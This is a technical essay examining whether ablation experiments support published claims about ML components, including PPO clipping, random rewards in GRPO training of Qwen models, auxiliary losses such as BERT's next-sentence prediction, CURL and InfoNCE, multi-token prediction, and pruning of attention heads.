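The stated purpose of clipping in PPO is to keep each new policy near the old one. Engstrom and colleagues found that on Humanoid, the largest ratios between new and old action probabilities regularly exceeded 1 + ε, with or without PPO's code-level optimizations. Every round of updates starts with this ratio at 1, where the clipped and unclipped objectives have the same gradient, so the first step can carry the policy well past the limit. Once a good action's ratio is above 1 + ε, its term in the objective has zero gradient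 and so does not pull the ratio back. How far the policy moves therefore depends heavily on the step size and the optimizer.

The average KL divergence stayed small in PPO, roughly as TRPO's constraint would require, but its course over training depended on the implementation details. It kept rising without them, but peaked halfway through training and then fell when they were included. Something in PPO was therefore keeping each new policy close to the previous one on average, but the clipping term alone could not explain how.

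The last row of the table tests clipping more directly. PPO without clipping did about as well as standard PPO on Humanoid, and on Hopper the intervals overlap. Engstrom and colleagues concluded that clipping was not necessary for high performance. On Walker2d, however, the unclipped version scored 2867 against 3292, and the intervals do not overlap. That 425-point loss is most of PPO's original 501-point lead over TRPO, so their conclusion is too strong. They also chose the unclipped version's details by a separate search, so it was not a matched control and might have done worse with PPO's standard settings.

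The claim that clipping made PPO better than TRPO survives at most in part. Clipping probably accounts for a good share of the gain on one of three tasks and little or none of it on the other two.

### Rewarding answers at random

The clipped objective later became part of the training of language models. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, a model writes out solutions to problems whose final answers a program can check. The usual algorithm, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), keeps PPO's clipping but calculates advantages differently. For each problem the model writes a group of G solutions, and solution i earns a reward rᵢ of 1 if its answer is correct and 0 otherwise. Its advantage is

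Aᵢ = ( rᵢ − mean(r₁, …, r_G) ) / std(r₁, …, r_G)

where std is the standard deviation. Every token (a word or piece of a word) in the solution counts as an action and gets the same advantage.

The claim here is that models improve because the reward separates correct solutions from incorrect ones. Researchers can test this by randomizing the reward, since deleting it would leave nothing to drive the training. Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) did this in *Spurious Rewards*, giving each solution a reward of 1 or 0 at random, with equal probability. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, an Alibaba model specialized for mathematics, and tested it on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition-style problems.

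Correct rewards raised accuracy by 29.1 points, from 49.4 per cent, and random rewards raised it by 21.4. Rewarding only solutions that matched a particular wrong answer raised it by 24.1, and rewarding any solution that put its answer in the requested box raised it by 13.8. When the probability of a random reward was changed to 0.7, 0.3 or even 0.001, accuracy still eventually rose by 15 to 20 points. At a probability of zero, accuracy did not change, as expected, because identical rewards make every advantage zero.

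Random rewards often go to correct solutions because the model already solves about half the problems, but this doesn't explain why they help. GRPO subtracts the group's mean reward, so random penalties go to correct solutions just as often.

The effect was mostly confined to Qwen models. Llama (from Meta) and OLMo2 (from the Allen Institute for AI) gained little from random rewards or got worse, while correct rewards still helped them. On the 2025 AIME math competition, whose problems postdate the training data of all the models tested, correct rewards had a clear advantage for Qwen2.5-Math-7B too, and the other rewards changed its accuracy by between −0.4 and +4.5 points. The claim that correct rewards work by identifying correct answers therefore survives in part. It holds for Llama and OLMo2, but roughly three quarters of Qwen2.5-Math-7B's gain on MATH-500 did not need that information.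 Researchers have since disputed why random rewards help at all, and have offered three main explanations.

### A bias from clipping

The first version of *Spurious Rewards*, from June 2025, offered clipping as a hypothesis and left the exact mechanism to future work. In the revised version, from February 2026, Shao and colleagues present clipping as the explanation and conclude that it amplifies behaviour the model already favours.

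The argument is that random rewards make positive and negative advantages equally likely, so without clipping the pushes on any token cancel out on average. Once a token has become more than 20 per cent likelier than it was at the start of a round, clipping removes the push from positive advantages but not from negative ones, so the average push is downward. Once the token has become more than 20 per cent less likely, the average push is upward. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) accepts this part of the account and gives the example of a token with probability 0.85. This token can never become 20 per cent likelier, because its probability would then be 1.02. Only the upward push can apply to it, so tokens that were already very likely tend to become likelier.

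For Qwen2.5-Math-7B, one such favoured behaviour was writing Python code in its solutions, though it could not run the code. Before the extra training, 65 per cent of its MATH-500 solutions contained code, and 60.9 per cent of those were correct, compared with 28.0 per cent of the rest. Training on random rewards raised the share with code to as much as 95.6 per cent. Shao and colleagues then forced the behaviour without any training, by making every solution begin with a sentence saying it would use Python. This raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score by 15.0 points but lowered that of a Llama model of similar size by 21.6.

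This is good evidence that code matters, but code cannot be the whole explanation. When Shao and colleagues rewarded only solutions without Python, the gain from the box-format reward disappeared, but the MATH-500 gain from rewarding wrong answers did not.

They also tested clipping itself by removing it in three ways. None of the runs reproduced the gain within 650 training steps. But runs from other random starting points varied widely, and some improved by chance, so three failures are weak evidence.

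Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Exploration vs Exploitation*, repeated the experiment and got the opposite result. In several runs with the same model and settings, accuracy often rose without clipping and sometimes fell with it. Clipping affected at most 0.2 per cent of tokens. It made the model's outputs more uniform, but accuracy was sometimes better and sometimes worse when this happened. They also proved that the ordinary part of the training signal was at least 17 times as large as the correction from clipping.

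The bound is weaker evidence than it appears, because under random rewards the ordinary signal averages zero and much of it cancels over hundreds of steps, while a small bias in one direction can build up. The runs without clipping are stronger evidence. If accuracy can rise without clipping, clipping is not necessary for the effect, although it may still contribute when present.

### Memorized test problems

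Wu and colleagues argued that Qwen's training data overlapped with the benchmark used to test it, a problem called contamination. They gave models the first 60 per cent of each MATH-500 problem and asked them to continue it. Qwen2.5-Math-7B reproduced the rest of the problem word for word in 54.6 per cent of cases and gave the correct answer to 53.6 per cent of the incomplete problems. The figures for Llama3.1-8B were 3.8 and 2.4 per cent. On a version of LiveMathBench released in May 2025, after Qwen2.5, the Qwen model's figures fell to 0.0 and 2.0 per cent. These results are strong evidence of contamination for MATH-500.

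Evidence of contamination does not establish that it caused the gains, so Wu and colleagues repeated the training on newly generated arithmetic problems that no model could have memorized. Correct rewards steadily improved performance. Random rewards gave small, unstable gains on five-step problems and no reliable gain on ten-step problems, and rewarding only incorrect answers made performance collapse.

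The new problems are an imperfect control because newness is not their only difference from MATH-500. They are long calculations with decimal answers rather than problems stated in words, and Wu and colleagues had to replace the yes-or-no reward for correct answers with one that gave partial credit for close answers. A habit such as writing code in a familiar style might help on MATH-500 but not on the new problems.

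Wu and colleagues also found that part of the gain came from recovering accuracy lost to the prompt format, not from better mathematics. The official chat format sharply lowered the untrained model's score, and after training on random rewards, accuracy rose to about what the untrained model achieved without the format. The starting score of 49.4 per cent was therefore probably too low, and the 21.4-point gain overstates what the training added. Chen and colleagues cite work by Oertell and colleagues, who likewise traced the reported gains to evaluation artifacts and algorithmic heuristics, and found that random rewards sometimes made reasoning worse.

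In *Spurious Rewards Paradox*, Yan, Li and colleagues (2026) looked for the memorized answers inside Qwen2.5-Math-7B. They collected the questions that the model answered correctly only after training on spurious rewards, then restored the original parameters in one type of sublayer in layers 18 to 20. Accuracy on those questions fell from 98 to 86 per cent for MATH-500 and from 88 to 72 per cent for the MinervaMath benchmark, but stayed at 70 per cent for LiveMathBench. Yan and colleagues concluded that these layers trigger the recall of stored answers.

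Two figures weaken that conclusion. The original model scored 78 per cent on the selected MATH-500 questions in this experiment, although it had supposedly got all of them wrong, so many of the changes from wrong to right may have come from chance or from how the questions were posed. MinervaMath, where restoring the layers did the most damage, is also a poor example of a leaked benchmark, because in Wu and colleagues' completion test Qwen2.5-Math-7B reproduced only 0.37 per cent of the benchmark's problems from the first 60 per cent of the text.

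In a later, more selective test, Yan and colleagues weakened 50 units in layer 19 only when a probe indicated that the model was recalling an answer. Of 128 MATH-500 questions that had gone from wrong to right, the model then got 19 wrong, while its accuracy on LiveMathBench did not change. This suggests that memory contributed to some of the gain. The other 109 answers stayed correct, either because they did not depend on memory or because the intervention failed to suppress it.

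### Model strength

The third explanation is that random rewards help models that are already good at the task. Chen and colleagues supported it with a formula. If n of the G solutions to a problem are correct, then random rewards deprive the correct ones of an average of

n(G − n) / G

units of credit, compared with accurate rewards. With 16 solutions the loss is 4 when 8 are correct and 1.75 when 14 are. The variance is a quarter of the same expression, so it shrinks as well, which fits the observation that strong models have smoother training curves.

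However, the formula does not explain why accuracy rises. Accurate rewards would have given the correct solutions exactly n(G − n)/G units, so random rewards remove all of that on average, for strong and weak models alike. The loss is also 1.75 when 2 of the 16 solutions are correct. A strong model has less to lose from a random update, but the formula shows no gain for it.

The experiments are more persuasive. Chen and colleagues trained a Llama model that had already learned from the outputs of DeepSeek-R1, a strong reasoning model. Without clipping, random rewards raised its accuracy on MATH-500 from 65.6 to 76.6 per cent within 100 steps, but training then became unstable and accuracy dropped. With clipping, it improved about as much as Qwen2.5-Math-7B. A smaller and weaker Qwen model did not gain as much. The effect is therefore not unique to Qwen, and memorization was not enough without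 a strong model. But Chen and colleagues acknowledged that both the original Llama model and its teacher showed signs of contamination on MATH-500, so the experiment cannot rule out that the gains required memorized problems.

Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Probe with Participation Trophies*, avoided this problem by using newly generated arithmetic questions. They studied two published copies of OLMo-2 saved during its original training, one from the end of the main phase and one from shortly after the start of the next phase, which used more selected and task-focused data. They trained both copies on the same sets of solutions and random rewards, 16 times for each combination.

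| Source of the solutions | Average gain, earlier copy | Average gain, later copy |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier copy | 0.6 points | 4.5 points |
| Later copy | 2.9 points | 13.7 points |

Both copies learned from the same solutions with the same rewards, so solution quality and chance differences in the rewards cannot explain why the later copy gained more. This result counts against Chen and colleagues' formula, which depends only on how many solutions are correct. It is consistent with a looser version of their idea, in which the model's earlier training determines what random updates can bring out. Memorized answers cannot explain gains on new problems, although they may explain some of the gains on MATH-500.

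The runs behind each average differed widely. When the later copy wrote its own solutions during training, the average gain was 26.8 points, but most of that came from four of the eight runs. Across twelve copies from the second phase, the average gain ranged from −11.8 to +26.8 points, and only three averaged more than 10. An experimenter who did only one or two runs could have reported a large benefit, no effect or serious harm.

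In another experiment, Mao and colleagues replaced the text of every training question with random tokens but kept the instruction to solve a maths problem and show the reasoning. Accuracy on real test problems rose from 20.5 per cent to 68.5 per cent in the best of 32 runs. When they replaced the instruction as well, accuracy never went above 23 per cent. The training data contained no maths problems in either case, so the model could not have been practising mathematics in the usual sense. It may have learned to use an existing ability more consistently. Mao and colleagues acknowledge that the cause may be as superficial as a better way of choosing output tokens.

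### The dispute in late 2026

The 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning accepted both the paper attributing the gains to clipping and the paper by Yan and colleagues attributing them to memorized answers. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, October 2026) reviewed 58 studies of faulty rewards and called the question open, noting that the competing experiments used different prompts, clipping and models.

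The explanations are compatible. Wu and colleagues combine two of them, proposing that clipping makes memorized answers more likely. The experiments suggest that random updates can strengthen whatever a model already tends to do, which raises the score if that behavior helps on the test. For Qwen2.5-Math-7B on MATH-500, these tendencies probably included writing code, recalling answers and adapting to the chat format. No experiment has yet measured all three in the same runs, with enough runs to average out chance variation, so it is unknown how much each contributed to the 21.4 points.

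The dispute also affects studies of other rewards, because 44 of the 46 studies in the review that trained a model used one from the Qwen family. If such a study introduces a new reward and reports a gain on MATH-500, the gain may owe little to what the reward measures. The conference summary of *Spurious Rewards* recommends testing new methods on several model families and including runs with spurious rewards as controls. Researchers could then credit a gain to the information in a new reward only if that reward outperformed a random one.

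## Auxiliary losses and what they were said to teach

Researchers used random rewards to find out whether a model needed the information in its main training signal. The same question arises when they add a second signal. An auxiliary loss is an extra training objective, meant to teach a model something that the main loss does not teach or teaches too slowly. Training then minimizes a weighted sum:

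L = L_main + w · L_aux

An auxiliary loss often has its own output layer, called a head, which engineers usually discard after training. Testing the loss therefore requires retraining the model without it. But researchers often introduce an auxiliary loss together with a new input format or altered images, and those changes may produce the gain.

### Next-sentence prediction

*BERT* (Devlin, Chang and colleagues, 2018) introduced a Google language model trained on two objectives. In the main one, the model learned to recover hidden words in a passage from the words on both sides. In the auxiliary one, next-sentence prediction, it learned to tell whether the second of two stretches of text followed the first or came from a random place in the training text, with each case occurring half the time. Devlin and colleagues argued that tasks such as question answering depend on the relationship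 between two sentences, which ordinary language modelling does not directly capture.

"BERT: Pre-training of Deep Bidirectional Transformers for Language Understanding" tested whether next-sentence prediction teaches a model how sentences relate by training one without that auxiliary loss. Accuracy on QNLI, which asks whether a sentence answers a question, fell from 88.4 to 84.9 per cent. Scores fell much less on MNLI, which asks whether one sentence follows from another (84.4 to 83.9), and on the SQuAD 1.1 reading test (88.5 to 87.9). Sentiment classification, which uses single sentences, fell by only 0.1 points, as expected if the claim is right. But paraphrase detection fell by only 0.2 points, although it depends on comparing two sentences.

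A year later, *RoBERTa* (Liu, Ott and colleagues, 2019) compared four input formats for training the same network, two with the auxiliary loss and two without. The scores are medians over five random initializations.

| Input | Next-sentence loss | SQuAD 1.1 | SQuAD 2.0 | MNLI | Sentiment | RACE (exam questions) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two segments of several sentences | yes | 90.4 | 78.7 | 84.0 | 92.9 | 64.2 |
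| Two single sentences | yes | 88.7 | 76.2 | 82.9 | 92.1 | 63.0 |
| Continuous text, may run into the next document | no | 90.4 | 79.1 | 84.7 | 92.5 | 64.8 |
| Continuous text from one document | no | 90.6 | 79.7 | 84.7 | 92.7 | 65.6 |

The models without the loss did as well as or better than the original format on everything except sentiment, where they were slightly behind.

Liu and colleagues suggested that the results disagree because Devlin and colleagues may have deleted the loss but kept the paired inputs. Half of those inputs join two unrelated texts. A model trained on them without the loss has to predict hidden words from context that is often partly irrelevant, and no objective directly trains it to recognize when that is so. Liu and colleagues removed the pairs along with the loss. Both results can therefore be correct. The loss may help a model that trains on pairs, mainly by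 repairing damage that the pairs cause, while training on continuous text avoids that damage.

This explanation is plausible but untested. Testing it would require training a model on paired segments without the loss, using Liu and colleagues' own code. Their comparison also left out QNLI, the task with by far the largest drop in the original ablation. Other training details mattered at least as much as the loss. With the original format and the loss, their version scored 90.4 on SQuAD 1.1, against 88.5 for the published BERT, and shortening the segments to single sentences lowered the score by 1.7 points.

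BERT learned the auxiliary task with 97 to 98 per cent accuracy. But a random second segment usually comes from a different document, so the model can often find the answer from the change of topic alone. High accuracy is therefore weak evidence that it learned how one sentence relates to the next. On the tasks that Liu and colleagues reported, removing both the loss and its paired inputs did not hurt performance.

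### Contrastive losses and mutual information

A contrastive loss trains a network to match two views of the same thing, such as two parts of one photograph, and to tell them apart from views of other things. The network's output for a view is called a representation, and other programs can use it as input, for example to classify the photograph. By 2019 such methods held the records for learning to classify images from mostly unlabelled data. Many papers explained this success by mutual information, which measures how much one variable reveals about another:

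I(X; Y) = E[ log( p(x, y) / (p(x) p(y)) ) ]

It is zero if X and Y are independent. Nobody can calculate it exactly for photographs, so researchers maximize a quantity that cannot exceed it on average. The best known is InfoNCE:

I_NCE = E[ (1/K) Σᵢ log( exp f(xᵢ, yᵢ) / ((1/K) Σⱼ exp f(xᵢ, yⱼ)) ) ] ≤ I(X; Y)

Here xᵢ and yᵢ are the representations of the two views of example i, K is the batch size, and the critic f scores how well two representations match. The contrastive loss, −I_NCE, is low when the critic can pick out the right partner for each xᵢ from the K candidates. According to the standard explanation, lowering the loss forces the two representations to share more information, which makes them more useful.

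Tschannen, Djolonga and colleagues tested that explanation in *On Mutual Information Maximization for Representation Learning* (2019), using the top and bottom halves of images of handwritten digits as the two views. After training, they measured how accurately a linear classifier could identify the digit from the representation of the top half. A linear classifier given the raw pixels was about 85 per cent accurate.

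Tschannen and colleagues first used encoders (the networks that produce the representations) that were invertible, meaning that the input can always be recovered exactly from the output. With such an encoder, the mutual information between the two halves is the same for every setting of its parameters. Both I_NCE and the classifier's accuracy still rose during training, so an increase in mutual information could not explain the improvement. They then trained an invertible encoder to make the classifier's job hard. Accuracy fell below that of raw pixels, although the mutual information was still at its maximum. Similarly, a compressed image file contains everything in the picture, but a linear classifier could do little with its bits.

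A further experiment used encoders that could discard information but initially came close to copying their input. The researchers added the same random noise to both halves of the input, so that discarding the noise would reduce the mutual information. During training, the encoders became steadily harder to invert while accuracy improved, apparently because they suppressed the noise. A function can be invertible in principle and still be numerically difficult to reverse, so this result does not prove that the encoders lost information.

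Tschannen and colleagues tested the standard explanation more directly by varying the critic. A more flexible critic can bring the bound closer to the true mutual information, so on that explanation it should give better representations. All the critics came close to I_NCE's upper limit of log K, so the researchers used a second bound without that limit to compare tightness. The simplest critic had the loosest bound and the best accuracy. The most flexible critic had a tighter bound, but its representations barely beat raw pixels.

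Finally, they trained two kinds of encoder to reach exactly the same value of the bound. One was a convolutional network, which applies the same small filters across the image, and the other was a generic network of similar size. The convolutional encoder gave clearly better representations. Both networks reached about 94 per cent accuracy when trained directly on digit labels, so the difference did not come from one being generally better at the task.

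Common practice also conflicts with the explanation. InfoNCE is a valid lower bound on mutual information only if the examples in a batch are independent, and Tschannen and colleagues proved that it can otherwise exceed the true value. Yet in earlier work on speech, researchers got better results by drawing negative examples from the same speaker, which breaks this condition.

These results show that high mutual information is not enough to make a representation useful, and that a better bound can come with a worse representation. Mutual information still matters, because a representation that shares none with the image is useless. The experiments were small, and other ways of judging a representation might favour different encoders. But the contrastive loss helped even where the true mutual information could not change, so the verdict is "wrong explanation".

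Tschannen and colleagues proposed a replacement from metric learning, a field that trains networks to place similar items close together and dissimilar ones far apart. The InfoNCE formula can be rewritten as

I_NCE = log K − E[ (1/K) Σᵢ log( 1 + Σ_{j≠i} exp( f(xᵢ, yⱼ) − f(xᵢ, yᵢ) ) ) ]

With a simple critic, the second term is a loss that metric learning already used. This view fits the success of simple critics, which just measure similarity, and it makes the choice of wrong answers a central design question. But the algebra only redescribes the loss, and Tschannen and colleagues offered the account as plausible without running an experiment that could have refuted it.

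### Cropped images and the CURL loss

Contrastive losses were also used in reinforcement learning. A program that controls a simulated robot from camera images usually needs far more training than one that receives exact positions and velocities. In *CURL*, Srinivas, Laskin and Abbeel (2020) attributed this gap to poor representations. Their method takes two random 84-by-84-pixel crops of each 100-by-100 camera image and adds an InfoNCE-style loss that trains the network to match crops of the same image. After 100,000 simulation steps, its median score on six robot tasks was 1.9 times that of Dreamer, a leading competing method. After 500,000 steps, it matched the median score of a program that received exact positions and velocities.

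In CURL, the underlying learning algorithm, SAC, also received the cropped images. CURL therefore differed from plain SAC in two ways, the auxiliary loss and the cropping. Such random changes to images, called data augmentation, were already standard in image classification.

Within weeks, the three researchers who wrote CURL joined others to test augmentation alone. *Reinforcement Learning with Augmented Data* (Laskin, Lee and colleagues, 2020) trained SAC on randomly cropped or shifted images with no auxiliary loss, a method called RAD. The table gives average scores after 100,000 steps on tasks where the maximum score is 1,000.

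| Task | Plain SAC | CURL | RAD (augmentation only) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spin an object with a finger | 224 | 767 | 856 |
| Swing up a pole on a cart | 200 | 582 | 828 |
| Reach a target | 136 | 538 | 826 |
| Run (cheetah) | 130 | 299 | 447 |
| Walk | 127 | 403 | 504 |
| Catch a ball in a cup | 97 | 769 | 840 |

RAD, which used augmentation alone, gained more than CURL on all six tasks. But it was not a matched control, because it cropped images only on the walking task. On the other five it shifted them within a larger frame, and *Reinforcement Learning with Automated Auxiliary Loss Search* (2022) pointed out that the resulting images were larger than CURL's. On the walking task, where both methods cropped images, RAD still scored higher on average, though its runs varied widely.

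Li, Shang and colleagues (2022), in *Does Self-supervised Learning Really Improve Reinforcement Learning from Pixels?*, ran a better-controlled comparison, giving every method the same amount of data. They compared 19 versions of SAC with auxiliary losses against a version with augmentation alone, using ten runs each on the same six tasks. Eleven of the 19 failed to improve on augmentation alone. Some did worse than SAC without augmentation, so a badly chosen loss can undo augmentation's benefit. No single loss beat RAD or DrQ, another method that relies only on augmentation. An automated search for the best weighted combination of losses found one that was marginally better than RAD but worse than DrQ. On a real robot arm, the program learned nothing useful without augmentation, and augmentation alone beat both CURL and a combination found by the search.

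The finding does not hold for Atari video games. Srinivas and colleagues had reported that CURL improved on a strong baseline in 19 of 26 games (their table of scores shows 18). In seven games with 20 runs each, Li and colleagues found that augmentation made the same baseline worse, so it cannot explain a gain there. But CURL's loss brought no significant improvement either. The only loss that did trained the network to reconstruct its input image.

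For the simulated robots, the contrastive loss was largely unnecessary once the images were augmented. The idea behind it may still be partly right. Laskin and colleagues separated the two effects of cropping, moving the picture and hiding its edges, and found that most of the gain came from the movement. That suggests the program benefits from learning to treat shifted images alike. CURL trains it to do this directly through the loss, while RAD does so indirectly by training on many shifted copies. Laskin and colleagues also noted that a contrastive loss, unlike augmentation alone, can train a network before any reward is available, an advantage that none of the six tasks tested.

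### An automated ablation in cell biology

Software can now run some of these tests automatically. Xia, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *AblateCell*, built a language-model agent that reproduces a published model's results, then removes parts of the model's code one at a time, retrains the model and measures how the results change. They applied it to three models that predict how altering a cell's genes affects its gene activity.

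One of them, CPA, is designed to separate a cell's underlying state from the effect of a treatment, so that it can predict combinations absent from its training data. It enforces this separation with an adversarial discriminator, a second network trained to identify the treatment from the encoded cell state. An auxiliary loss trains the encoder to make that network fail. When the agent removed the discriminator, CPA's prediction error fell by 2.86 per cent. Xia and colleagues count a part as critical only if removing it changes the score by at least 5 per cent, so this result suggests that the discriminator is unneeded but is not good evidence that it did harm. The figure also does not show the error separately for unfamiliar combinations, where the discriminator was supposed to matter.

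Other parts mattered much more. Removing CPA's unified latent embedding, its shared internal encoding, raised the error by 30.35 per cent. GEARS represents relations between genes as a network, and removing the part that passes information between related genetic changes raised its error by 89.7 per cent, although the correlation between predicted and real gene activity fell by only 0.012. These results support claims that the parts improve performance, but not claims about why they do. They also cannot be used to estimate how often claims survive ablation, because the agent was designed to look for the parts with the largest effects.

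### Multi-token prediction and planning

An auxiliary loss in current language models has a better record, at least on small problems. A language model normally learns to predict the next token. In multi-token prediction, which Gloeckle and colleagues introduced in 2024, k heads predict the next k tokens at once, and training minimizes

L = −(1/T) Σₜ (1/k) Σₘ log pₘ( x_{t+m} | x₁, …, x_t )

where T is the length of the text and pₘ is the prediction of head m, with m running from 1 to k. The Chinese company DeepSeek used a variant to train its V3 model. The stated benefit is that a model which has to predict further ahead learns to plan.

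*How Transformers Learn to Plan via Multi-Token Prediction* (Huang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tested this on puzzles that require planning. In the simplest, several paths lead out from a starting point, and the model has to write out the one that reaches a given goal. Only the first step is hard, because after that each point has a single way forward. During ordinary training the model always receives the correct earlier steps, so it can learn to follow the path without learning to choose it. With two paths of five points each, models trained to predict only the next token stayed at 50 per cent accuracy, which is chance, however much data they had. Training them to predict one further token raised accuracy to 100 per cent with 500,000 examples. All the models used only the next-token head when tested, so the extra heads helped by changing what the model learned.

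Multi-token prediction might have helped only by removing the shortcut. Huang and colleagues checked this with a puzzle that branches at every step, where following the path is never enough. Next-token training now made progress, but multi-token prediction still did better in most settings, especially with little data or a small model. On Countdown, which asks for a sum that reaches a target number, the result rose modestly, from 60.3 per cent with one head to 64.9 per cent with seven. The gain was much larger on 3-SAT, a logic puzzle, where the corresponding figures were 10.4 and 87.5 per cent.

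Huang and colleagues also looked for planning inside the models. In a two-layer model trained with two heads, the first layer picked out the goal and the second found the point that leads to it, so the model worked backwards. The model trained on next tokens showed no such pattern. For the smallest version of the puzzle, they proved that the extra head produces this behaviour because it gives the first layer its own training signal. An eight-layer model on larger puzzles showed similar patterns. This is much more support than the claims for next-sentence prediction or mutual information had, though the researchers did not disable the backward search in a trained model to see whether accuracy collapsed.

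The evidence from ordinary language is weaker. Zuhri, Fuadi and Aji (2025), in *Predicting the Order of Upcoming Tokens Improves Language Modeling*, trained models of up to 7 billion parameters with each objective. At the largest size, next-token training beat multi-token prediction on seven of nine standard benchmarks and on both mathematics tests, with mixed results for code. The comparison put multi-token prediction at a disadvantage, because they removed three layers from the main network to offset the parameters in the extra heads. *Efficient Pre-Training with Token Superposition* (2026) also describes the benefit to smaller models as limited.

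Zuhri and colleagues argued that predicting distant tokens exactly is too hard to be a good auxiliary task. Their alternative trains the model only to rank upcoming words by how soon they will appear. It needs one extra output layer, and at 7 billion parameters it beat next-token training on seven of nine benchmarks. It also solved path puzzles on which multi-token prediction failed, which appears to conflict with Huang and colleagues' results. The two studies used different heads (full network layers in one, single linear layers in the other), so the planning benefit may depend on the design.

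The claim that multi-token prediction teaches planning survives in part. It holds for small models on several kinds of puzzle, but whether large models gain from the loss for the same reason is still open. *Toward Consistent World Models with Multi-Token Prediction and Latent Semantic Enhancement* (2026) warns that a model can improve on reasoning tests by learning shortcuts that ignore the rules of the problem, so better scores would not settle the question.

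## Attention heads

Attention heads, unlike auxiliary losses, remain in the finished model, so researchers can switch one off without retraining. The results depend heavily on whether researchers remove heads one at a time or together, and whether they train the model further afterwards.

Attention is the step in which a transformer moves information between tokens. The transformer keeps a vector (a list of numbers) for each token, and an attention layer computes a query, a key and a value from each vector. It compares each token's query with the keys of other tokens, turns the scores into weights, and outputs the weighted average of the values:

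Attention(Q, K, V) = softmax( QKᵀ / √d_k ) V

The rows of Q, K and V are the queries, keys and values, and d_k is the number of entries in each key. Softmax makes each token's weights positive and makes them sum to 1. In "the dog barked because it was hungry", if the weight from "it" to "dog" is 0.8, the output for "it" consists mostly of the value for "dog".

One set of weights can follow only one pattern at a time. A transformer layer therefore runs several attention calculations in parallel, called heads, and mixes their outputs with a final matrix W^O:

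headᵢ = Attention( XWᵢ^Q, XWᵢ^K, XWᵢ^V )

output = [head₁, …, head_h] W^O

Each attention head applies its own trained matrices Wᵢ to the token vectors X. One head might attend to the previous word while another links verbs to their objects. *Analyzing Multi-Head Self-Attention* (Voita, Talbot and colleagues, 2019) reports that, in the 2017 paper that introduced the transformer, a model with eight heads scored almost 1 BLEU point higher than a model of the same size with one head. BLEU measures how closely a machine translation matches a human one, on a scale of 0 to 100. *A Capacity-Based Rationale for Multi-Head Attention* (2025) argues on theoretical grounds that having several heads helps because it reduces interference between the relations a layer has to represent, as long as each head is not too small.

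This section covers the claims that each of the model's many heads is necessary, and that the attention weights show which words the model relied on, so a chart of the weights explains the answer.

### Removing heads

Michel, Levy and Neubig (2019), in *Are Sixteen Heads Really Better than One?*, removed heads from BERT and from an English-to-French translation model with 16 heads in each attention layer, without retraining either. They first set the output of one head at a time to zero. Of the 96 heads in the translation model's encoder, which reads the English sentence, only 8 changed the BLEU score significantly when removed, and 4 of those removals raised it.

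"Are Sixteen Heads Really Better than One?" reduced one layer at a time to its single best head. BERT did not lose a significant amount of accuracy, whichever layer was reduced. Reducing most layers of the translation model also did little harm, but reducing the last of the layers that connect the French output to the English input lowered its BLEU score by 13.6 points, from about 36.

Removing many heads from across the model did more damage than the single removals would suggest. Michel and colleagues ranked the heads by how sensitive the loss was to each one and deleted them starting with the least important. They could delete about 20 per cent of the translation model's heads and 40 per cent of BERT's before performance dropped noticeably, after which it fell sharply. Most of the translation model's heads therefore had to stay, even though 88 of its 96 encoder heads made no significant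 difference when removed individually. This would be expected if several heads can do the same job.

Voita and colleagues let the model adapt while it lost heads. They multiplied each head's output by a gate gᵢ between 0 and 1 and continued training the finished model on

L = L_translation + λ Σᵢ P(gᵢ ≠ 0)

where P(gᵢ ≠ 0) is the probability that head i stays switched on, and a larger λ removes more heads. In an English-to-Russian model, they removed 38 of the 48 encoder heads at a cost of 0.15 BLEU. In a model trained on film subtitles, which have shorter sentences, they removed 44 of the 48 for 0.25 BLEU. They kept the decoder, the half that writes the translation, fixed during this training so that it could not take over the lost work.

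"Analyzing Multi-Head Self-Attention" (Voita et al., 2019) also pruned heads from the encoder and decoder together, starting from 144, and compared the pruned models with models trained from scratch without the same heads. The table gives BLEU scores for English-to-Russian translation.

| Heads kept | Pruned from the full model | Trained from scratch |
|---|---|---|
| 144 | – | 29.60 |
| 75 | 29.62 | 29.47 |
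| 58 | 29.36 | 28.95 |
| 36 | 29.06 | 28.56 |
| 26 | 28.90 | 28.41 |

"Analyzing Multi-Head Self-Attention" (2019) pruned attention heads from a trained translation model. Removing nearly half of the heads didn't lower the BLEU score, and removing 82 per cent, which left 26, lowered it by 0.7. A model trained from scratch with the same 26 heads scored 1.2 BLEU below the full model. Extra heads may therefore help during training even if the finished model can do without them, so a test on a finished model could wrongly suggest that they were never needed. The models with fewer heads also have fewer parameters, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the number of heads.

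The heads that survived pruning longest tended to have recognisable roles. Voita and colleagues found heads that nearly always attended to a neighbouring word, heads that followed grammatical relations such as verb and object, and one that attended to the rarest word in the sentence. An encoder pruned to 17 heads still had heads in all of these roles. With fewer heads, some roles moved to heads that had previously done something else. This supports the idea that heads specialise, but the researchers did not disable a role while keeping the rest of the head, so they did not show that the role itself helped.

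*Specialization of softmax attention heads*, a 2026 theoretical study, found a similar surplus in a simplified model. With H heads and F hidden features to detect, removing about H − F heads caused little loss and left roughly one head per feature. The claim that many heads each do necessary work survives in part, because having several heads helps, but a trained model can usually do without a good share of them.

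### Attention weights as explanations

In *Attention is not Explanation*, Jain and Wallace (2019) tested whether attention weights show what a model relied on. They mainly studied models with a single attention step after a recurrent network, which reads text word by word. They reasoned that if the weights explain a prediction, they should agree with other measures of each word's importance, and changing them should change the prediction.

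Neither expectation held reliably. On film reviews, the rank correlation between attention weights and a gradient-based measure of importance averaged about 0.37 in a recurrent network and about 0.65 in a simpler network that processed each word separately. A correlation of 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. Jain and Wallace suggested that a recurrent network blends information from the whole text into each position before the attention step, so a large weight on a position may have little to do with the word there.

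"Attention is not Explanation" (Jain and Wallace, 2019) changed the attention weights in trained networks and kept everything else fixed. Randomly shuffling the weights often hardly affected the prediction, even when the original weights had singled out one or two words. The paper also searched for weights that differed as much as possible from the originals while moving the prediction by no more than 0.01. For one negative review, the original weights highlighted "waste" and the substitute weights highlighted "was", but the prediction was the same. One exception was when a network predicted from a hospital record that a patient had diabetes. Changing the weights usually did change that output, probably because a few words were enough to indicate the diagnosis.

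Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, objected that this method separated the attention weights from the network that computes them. Jain and Wallace had searched for new weights separately for each text, so there might be no trained model that would produce all of them. Finding a second explanation also does not make the original one false.

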